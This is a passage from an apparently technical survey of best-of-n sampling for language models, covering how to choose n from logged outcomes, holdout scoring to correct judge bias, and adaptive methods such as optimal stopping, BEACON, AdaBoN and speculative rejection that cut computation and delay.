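The first term averages the predictions for the winners of all groups of n in the pool. The second adds the weighted difference between the logged response's actual outcome and its prediction. Suppose the model predicts 0.7 for best-of-8 on a prompt and 0.8 for the logged response, which has a weight of 3.8. The entry contributes 1.46 if the response was right and −2.34 if it was wrong. Neither value is possible as an accuracy, but the average over many entries is an unbiased estimate. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the weights are correct on average.

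The estimate becomes unreliable at large n because few logged responses rank high enough to matter. The effective number of entries is roughly the actual number times (2n − 1)/n². A log of 3,973 entries therefore has an effective size of about 930 at n = 8 and 31 at n = 256. Schweisthal and colleagues measured an effective size of about 25 at n = 256 in their own data.

### Choosing n from the estimates

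An obvious rule is to choose the n with the highest estimated value. But some estimates are too high by chance, and a developer who compares many values of n is likely to pick one of them. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore also propose a cautious rule. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the improvement over n = 1 for each candidate n, with its standard error.
2. Subtract a multiple of the standard error, large enough that all the resulting lower bounds hold together with 95% probability.
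3. Choose the n with the highest lower bound, or keep n = 1 if no bound is above zero.

Suppose the cautious rule subtracts 2.4 standard errors from each estimated gain to get a lower bound. An estimated gain of 3 points with a standard error of 1 has a lower bound of 0.6, while a gain of 6 points with a standard error of 3 has a lower bound of −1.2. The cautious rule picks the 3-point estimate because its lower bound is higher, whereas the obvious rule of choosing the largest estimate picks the 6-point one. With enough data, the cautious rule has at least a 95% chance of choosing a policy that is no worse on average than the reference model, but this guarantee doesn't apply to individual prompts.

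Both rules were tested on GSM8K, with the correctness of one response revealed for each of 3,973 questions. The candidates for n were the powers of two from 1 to 256. The table gives the change in accuracy on separate test questions, in percentage points, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Reward model | Reference model | Always n = 256 | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
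| OASST | Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| OASST | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| OASST | Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Skywork V2 | Gemma-2-2B | +23.7 | +22.9 | +20.6 |
| Skywork V2 | Llama-3.2-3B | +15.9 | +15.1 | +14.1 |
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3.5-4B | +3.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |

With Qwen and OASST, not selecting at all worked best. The obvious rule chose a harmful n in 73% of repetitions, and the cautious rule did so in 14%. With Llama and OASST, the rates were 53% and 12%. Neither rule chose a harmful n in the other four cases. When the reward model was good, the cautious rule lost up to 2.3 points of accuracy.

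A harm rate of 14% is still well above the 5% that the guarantee allows. The guarantee assumes a very large log, and at n = 256 the doubly robust method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time. Adding n = 512 as a candidate raised the harm rate for Qwen to 33%. Weighting the outcomes without a prediction model reduced it to 1%, but the wider intervals also made the cautious rule lose much more of the gain, which fell from 2.2 points to 0.4 for Qwen with Skywork.

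Schweisthal and colleagues tested a simpler method, which used a curve fitted on 3,500 other questions to convert scores into probabilities of being correct. Choosing n from these predictions alone gave higher average accuracy than choosing the n with the highest doubly robust estimate in all six cases, although the predicted accuracies were off by 1 to 10 points at n = 256. The simpler method failed in a simulation where the prediction model overrated the same rare, bad responses as the reward model. Choosing n from the predictions then gave n = 256, and true reward fell by 0.38. Choosing the n with the highest doubly robust estimate gained 0.069 out of a possible 0.071.

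### Judging a winner by the score that chose it

A language model judge may give the same response different scores. Using the same scores to pick the winner and to measure its quality therefore tends to overstate that quality. With 16 equally good responses and random judging errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner's score is 0.18 too high on average.

In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) avoid this by collecting several independent scores for each response and keeping some out of the selection. With three scores per response, they select a winner using two and judge it by the third. They repeat this with each score held out once and average the three results.

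The estimate is unbiased for a system that selects on two scores, which differs slightly from one that selects on all three. Shah and Li prove that with K scores per response, an unbiased estimate is possible only for systems that select on fewer than K. A developer who wants to select on all K can instead have the judge score the selected response again.

Removing the bias can increase the overall error. When K − 1 scores are used for selection and the judging errors are normally distributed, the worst-case squared error of an unbiased estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, while that of a biased estimate can shrink in proportion to 1/K. In simulations with 16 scores per response, reusing the selection scores gave a smaller squared error than holding out scores whenever two responses were tied for best, but holding out scores did better in some cases where all the responses were equally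 good.

The method also corrects only random errors. Most reward models give a response the same score every time, so scoring it again adds no information. If a judge consistently overrates long answers, the held-out scores overrate them too. In one of Shah and Li's simulations, 40% of the error variance was shared across repeated scores for a response, and the estimate was 0.14 too high on rewards between 0 and 1.

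### What a developer can do with the available information

A developer cannot establish from scores alone that selection helps at all. The safest choice is a small n and a reward model that others have tested on similar tasks, preferably with responses from the same language model. *Best-of-Tails* is an option for systems that already draw at least 50 samples per prompt, but a developer cannot tell from the scores whether its adjustments are right.

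A log with one outcome per prompt is enough to check a modest n. For an effective sample size of 1,000, a developer needs about 8,300 logged entries at n = 16 and 32,000 at n = 64. Ruling out larger values of n in advance makes sense, because including them raised the harm rate in the GSM8K tests. The extra samples must also come from the same version of the language model and the same settings as the logged responses. If the provider has since updated the model, the estimated ranks will be wrong.

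When true rewards are easy to obtain, as with mathematics questions that have known answers, labelling every response in each pool is better. The developer can then compare every n up to the pool size and confirm the chosen n on prompts not used to select it.

For open-ended requests, a developer may have human verdicts on only a few responses but a language model judge that can score every response. Treating the judge's scores as the true reward in HedgeTune would tune the system to the judge's mistakes. The doubly robust estimator can use both, taking the judge's scores as predictions and correcting them with the human verdicts.

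## What selection costs in computation and delay

Even when a larger n improves the true reward, the improvement may not justify the extra computation or the longer wait. With a fixed n, every prompt also gets the same number of responses, even when the first is already excellent. Several methods therefore determine during generation how many responses to draw, which prompts get them, or which unfinished responses to drop.

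### The price of n responses

Best-of-n generates n responses and scores each of them. Scoring can take more computation than generation. In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score the responses of a 3-billion-parameter language model. The reward model needs about 23 times as much arithmetic to read a token as the language model needs to write one, but it can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, which uses the hardware more efficiently.

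Memory limits how many responses a system can generate at once. The language model stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished response, so memory use grows with the number of responses and their length. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) could generate at most 120 responses at once on an H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Best-of-480 therefore needs four of these GPUs, or one GPU working about four times as long.

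Generating responses in parallel shortens the wait, but best-of-n still cannot select a response until the longest one is finished. If one response in ten runs past 1,000 tokens, a batch of 16 includes at least one such response 81% of the time. Jacobson and colleagues add that some responses have to queue when the server is full, and that decoding more of them together can slow every step. The user also sees nothing until scoring ends, whereas a chatbot generating a single response can display it word by word.

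Each extra sample also improves the result less than the one before. Under the win rate formula n/(n + 1), halving the gap to 100% takes roughly twice as many samples.

Suppose that a response's quality is its score quantile and that each sample carries a penalty of 0.005 on the same scale. The thirteenth sample adds 0.0055 to the average quality of best-of-n and the fourteenth adds 0.0048, so the best fixed n is 13. Average quality is then 0.929, or 0.864 after subtracting the total penalty.

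InferenceTimePessimism can need several times as many samples as best-of-n, while distillation moves the extra computation from every request to a single round of training.

### Stopping at the first good response

A system that uses the scores so far to decide whether to generate another response can do better than one with any fixed n. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats this as a case of Pandora's box, a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. A person faces a set of closed boxes, each of which costs a known amount to open and holds a reward drawn from a known distribution. The person opens boxes one at a time and can stop at any point, keeping the best reward found so far. For language models, opening a box means generating and scoring one response, and every box has the same distribution.

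The best rule is to stop at the first reward above a threshold τ, at which another draw would only just pay for itself:

average of max(0, reward − τ) = c

where c is the cost of a draw. When quality is a quantile, a new response beats τ with probability 1 − τ, and on average it does so by (1 − τ)/2. The left side is therefore (1 − τ)²/2, which gives

τ = 1 − √(2c)

The stopping rule, like the fixed-score rule that Beirami and colleagues compared with best-of-n, accepts the first response that reaches a set threshold. With a penalty c of 0.005 per draw, the threshold is 0.90, which one response in ten reaches. The rule therefore takes 10 draws on average and yields an average quality of 0.95. Best-of-n needs 19 draws for the same average. After subtracting the penalty for each draw, the stopping rule averages 0.90, compared with 0.855 for best-of-19 and 0.864 for the best fixed n.

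Jacobson and colleagues show that, at the same average quantile, the ideal stopping rule uses a fraction ½ − 1/(2n) fewer samples than best-of-n. By this measure, no rule can save as much as half of the samples, even if the distribution of scores is known exactly.

The saving comes with a long delay, because each draw has to finish before the next one starts. If a response takes five seconds, ten draws take 50 seconds. About 12% of prompts need more than 20 draws, which take over 100 seconds. A server that generates 19 responses in parallel could finish soon after the longest response is done.

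One-at-a-time sampling therefore suits offline work, such as producing training data overnight, because nobody is waiting for a particular answer and the hardware can stay busy by processing many prompts at once. Wan and colleagues used their stopping rule to generate preference pairs for seven rounds of DPO on mathematics problems. The trained model was about as accurate as one trained on pairs from best-of-16, and the average number of samples per prompt fell as training went on.

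Drawing responses in batches is a compromise between computation and delay. In *Batched Pandora's Box*, Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues (2026) study a version of the problem in which every batch has a set-up cost and a maximum size. The set-up cost can represent the delay of another round. Without a set-up cost, opening boxes one at a time is never worse than opening them in batches, since a person can always ignore the intermediate results.

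Suppose each batch adds a set-up penalty of 0.02 to the example. Drawing one response at a time then has a net value of 0.776, less than the 0.844 from a single batch of 13. The best rule draws eight at a time and stops once the top response scores above 0.856. It averages about 11 draws in 1.4 batches and has a net value of 0.856, so most of the advantage over a fixed n is gone.

### Estimating what another response would add

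The threshold depends on how the scores for a prompt are distributed, which the system has to estimate from the responses it draws. If the first few score poorly by chance, the system may underestimate how high later responses could score and stop too soon.

Kalayci and colleagues guard against this by stopping only when the best response beats an upper confidence bound on the threshold, which is the highest value that the scores so far make plausible. For rewards that follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, the true threshold is μ × log(μ/c). They prove that, as long as the confidence bound holds, the expected loss compared with Weitzman's rule is at most about μ, ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee is loose because μ is the value of one average response, so the experiments are better evidence of how well the rule works.

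The practical version works as follows:

1. Draw a minimum number of responses and take the exponential of each score.
2. Fit an exponential distribution to the values above the median.
3. Use the fit to estimate the score at the 99th percentile, which becomes the benchmark for this prompt.
4. Convert each score to an acceptance rate, min(1, 2 / (1 + exp(benchmark − score))).
5. Stop if the best acceptance rate reaches the upper bound on the threshold. Otherwise, draw another response and repeat.

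Step 4 calculates a response's acceptance rate by doubling the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers it to a response at the benchmark. The rate is 54% for a response one point below the benchmark and 9% for a response three points below. This lets a developer set one cost for all prompts, even though raw scores differ widely between prompts.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the rule on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. To reach acceptance rates of 75% or more, it needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than best-of-n, and the reduction grew with the target rate. When both methods used the same average number of responses on a prompt, the adaptive rule found the higher-scoring response in over 54% of comparisons for most cost settings, a small gain over the 50% expected from equally good methods.

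BEACON assumes that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. It draws three responses to estimate these, then updates the estimates after each further draw. It looks up the value of continuing in a precomputed table, based on how many standard deviations the best score so far is above the mean. BEACON stops when this value is no greater than the penalty for drawing a response divided by the estimated standard deviation, or when it reaches a maximum number of responses.

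Prompts whose responses all score alike get fewer samples. If the score distribution were known and each sample carried a penalty of 0.1, Weitzman's rule would continue sampling until the best score was about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean when the standard deviation was 2, but only about 0.5 standard deviations above it when the standard deviation was 0.5.

The table compares BEACON with best-of-32, both using the same 70-billion-parameter reward model. The mathematics figures are accuracy, and the AlpacaEval figures are win rates against GPT-4.

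| Language model | Task | Best-of-32 | BEACON | BEACON's average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AlpacaEval | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini | Mathematics | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |
| Grok-3-Mini | AlpacaEval | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

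BEACON used 51% to 88% fewer samples and lost 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Savings above one half are possible because it accepted slightly worse results and drew fewer samples for prompts where the scores hardly varied, a difference that quantiles don't show. A smaller n would also have produced some of the saving. Wan and colleagues checked this by giving both methods the same average number of samples, and BEACON still had higher accuracy.

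BEACON justifies its assumption that scores are normally distributed partly by the central limit theorem, but that theorem applies to sums and averages of many independent quantities, so it does not imply that individual scores are normal. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *AdaBoN*, plotted scores for many prompts and found that some distributions were skewed or had several peaks. BEACON partly compensates by replacing extremely low scores with the current mean before updating its estimates.

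BEACON can also draw samples in batches. With Llama on mathematics, drawing eight at a time was 2.85 times as fast as drawing one at a time, but it used 65% more memory and raised the average number of samples from 15.8 to 19.4.

### Sharing a budget among prompts

A system that handles many prompts at once can fix the total number of samples and give more of them to the prompts that benefit most. In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) train a small predictor to estimate, from the prompt alone, how much each additional sample would raise the best score. A greedy procedure then assigns samples one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest predicted gain.

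For tasks with right and wrong answers and a perfect checker, the predictor only has to estimate λ, the chance that one attempt succeeds. After b attempts, another one adds λ × (1 − λ)^b to the chance of having a correct answer. Suppose six samples are available for two problems, with success rates of 90% and 20%. The greedy procedure gives two samples to the first problem and four to the second, which solves 1.58 problems on average, compared with 1.49 if each problem gets three.

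On mathematics problems, Damani and colleagues matched the success rate of a uniform budget with 25% to 50% less computation, for budgets of at least eight samples per problem. On programming problems, their method helped at small budgets but did worse than a uniform budget at large ones, because the language model never solved about half of the problems and small prediction errors led the method to assign many samples to them. If the predictor gives an impossible problem a 1% chance of success, the greedy procedure assigns it 25 samples before it assigns a seventh to a problem with a 50% success rate. A version that grouped problems by predicted difficulty and gave every problem in a group the same budget avoided this failure.

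Both experiments assumed a perfect checker. On ordinary chat prompts, where a learned reward model scored the responses, the saving was 0% to 10%. Perfect predictions would have saved 15% to 25%. The saving reached 25% to 40% only on a test set made up of the prompts whose scores varied most and least.

Damani and colleagues' predictor needs retraining when the language model or the type of task changes. Raman and colleagues' AdaBoN needs no trained predictor because it draws a few responses to every prompt and estimates each prompt's score distribution from them. It simulates how much additional samples would raise each prompt's highest score, then allocates the remaining samples greedily and generates them in a second batch. Raman and colleagues prove that the expected highest score rises by less with each added sample for any score distribution with a finite mean, so greedy allocation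 would be optimal if the estimates were exact.

Adapting the number of samples to each prompt can increase the number of prompts that get a successful response. If responses to one prompt succeed 95% of the time and responses to another succeed 5% of the time, drawing 25 samples for each gives an average of 1.72 prompts with at least one success. Drawing ten for each and then giving the other 30 to whichever prompt has not yet succeeded raises the average to 1.87. In experiments with 12 pairs of language model and reward model, AdaBoN scored higher than a uniform budget of the same size and was competitive with one 20% larger.

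AdaBoN is meant for small groups of prompts with large budgets, as when a small model runs on a user's own device. It does not help with a single prompt because, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, it would generate as many responses as best-of-n but take twice as long.

### Dropping weak responses before they finish

Speculative rejection saves computation within a single prompt. Sun and colleagues observed that best-of-n leaves much of a GPU's memory unused early on, when all the responses are short. Their method fills that memory with extra candidates:

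1. Start many more responses than the GPU could hold at full length.
2. When memory is nearly full, score the unfinished responses with the reward model.
3. Stop the lowest-scoring share of them, such as half, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat until every remaining response is complete, then return the one with the highest score.

Suppose a GPU can hold 240,000 tokens, enough for 120 responses of 2,000 tokens. Speculative rejection could begin with 1,920 responses, which fill the memory after 125 tokens each. The system then cuts them to 960, which leaves room for each to reach 250 tokens. It halves the number again at 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, leaving 120 responses to finish. The system writes 720,000 tokens in total, compared with 3.84 million for best-of-1,920.

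Sun and colleagues report that, with Llama-3-8B and a Mistral-based reward model, their method reached scores on one GPU that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach in a similar time. Part of the speed-up may come from software, because they built an efficient system for their method but ran best-of-n with a standard library function. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, whose shorter responses left less time for rejection.

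GPT-4-Turbo also compared responses from speculative rejection and best-of-3,840 with those from best-of-120. Averaged over three language models, speculative rejection won 66% of its comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63%. With Mistral-7B, however, speculative rejection won 69% and best-of-3,840 won 76%.

Dropping low-scoring responses before they are finished can discard one that starts badly and improves later, such as a solution that tries one approach, notices an error and corrects it. For one prompt with 1,000 responses, Sun and colleagues found a substantial correlation between scores after 256 tokens and final scores. Dropping every response that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens, but a system cannot know in advance which response will win. Qiu and colleagues found little correlation when they scored the first third of longer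 responses.

Repeated cuts increase the risk of discarding the best candidate. If the candidate that would have won has a 90% chance of surviving each of four independent cuts, it survives all four only 66% of the time. The loss may still be small when several other candidates are nearly as good. Sun and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict the final score from a partial response, which would make it a value function.

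### Deciding whether to wait for a second batch

Jacobson and colleagues designed their method for live services, where the delay varies between requests. It draws at most two batches. After the first, it has the best score so far and the time the batch took. If the first batch was slow, the second probably will be too, because a busy server or a long prompt affects both.

If the best response so far is at quantile u, drawing N more raises the quantile of the best response by an average of

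N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1) / (N + 1)

For each N, the method subtracts a penalty for the N samples and another for the predicted delay, then chooses the N with the highest result. If no N gives a positive result, it returns the best response from the first batch.

Suppose the best response so far is at quantile u = 0.90, and the penalty is 0.001 per sample and 0.004 per second of delay. If the delay does not depend on batch size, the best second batch has 27 responses. It raises the quantile by 0.066 on average, or 0.039 after subtracting the penalty for the samples, so it is worth drawing if it takes no more than 9.8 seconds. If the second batch is likely to take as long as the first, the system draws it when the first took 5 seconds but not when it took 12.

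In practice, u is unknown. Jacobson and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve to the first batch's scores, then correct the estimate with a regression trained on other prompts that have many scored responses. Without the correction, the estimate tends to be too high, which would make a second batch look less useful than it is.

The evaluation was a simulation that used stored scores and artificial delays averaging five seconds for a batch of 80. The table shows how much the method saved at the average quantile of best-of-40, measured as the number of samples plus the delay converted to samples.

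| Delay grows with batch size | Cost of one second, in samples | Saving without using the first delay | Saving using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| No | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| No | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Partly | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| Partly | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| In proportion | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| In proportion | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% |

Adapting n has almost no benefit when a server can generate a batch of any size in the same time, because one large batch is then hard to improve on. It helps most when delay is heavily penalised and grows in proportion to batch size. The simulated conditions also suited the method, because delays varied widely between requests but the first batch's delay predicted the second's exactly. A test on a real server would show how often these conditions hold. Adapting n would also give users fewer samples at busy times, so answer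 quality could depend on when they asked.

### Errors in the score remain

All of these methods are designed to reach a high reward score with less computation or delay, and most of their experiments measure success by that same score. A method can therefore match best-of-n with fewer samples and still return the same overrated responses. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a miscalibrated reward model could make BEACON stop sampling at the wrong time. Budget sharing has a similar weakness, because erratic reward scores can make a prompt appear to need more samples.

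A stopping rule with a moderate threshold can reduce the harm. In the earlier example, a response's chance of being correct equals its reward-model quantile, except that every response in the top 1% is wrong. Best-of-19 is right 78% of the time. Stopping at the first response above the 0.90 quantile gives the same average quantile but is right 85% of the time, because it returns a random response from the top tenth, as the top-fraction rule does, instead of favouring the highest scores.

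This protection disappears as the cost per sample falls. At a cost of 0.00005, the threshold rises to 0.99, and every response the rule returns is wrong. Speculative rejection creates a similar risk by making it practical to select from thousands of candidates. A developer who has estimated the best n for true reward can use that estimate to limit the threshold or the number of starting candidates, even when the budget allows more.
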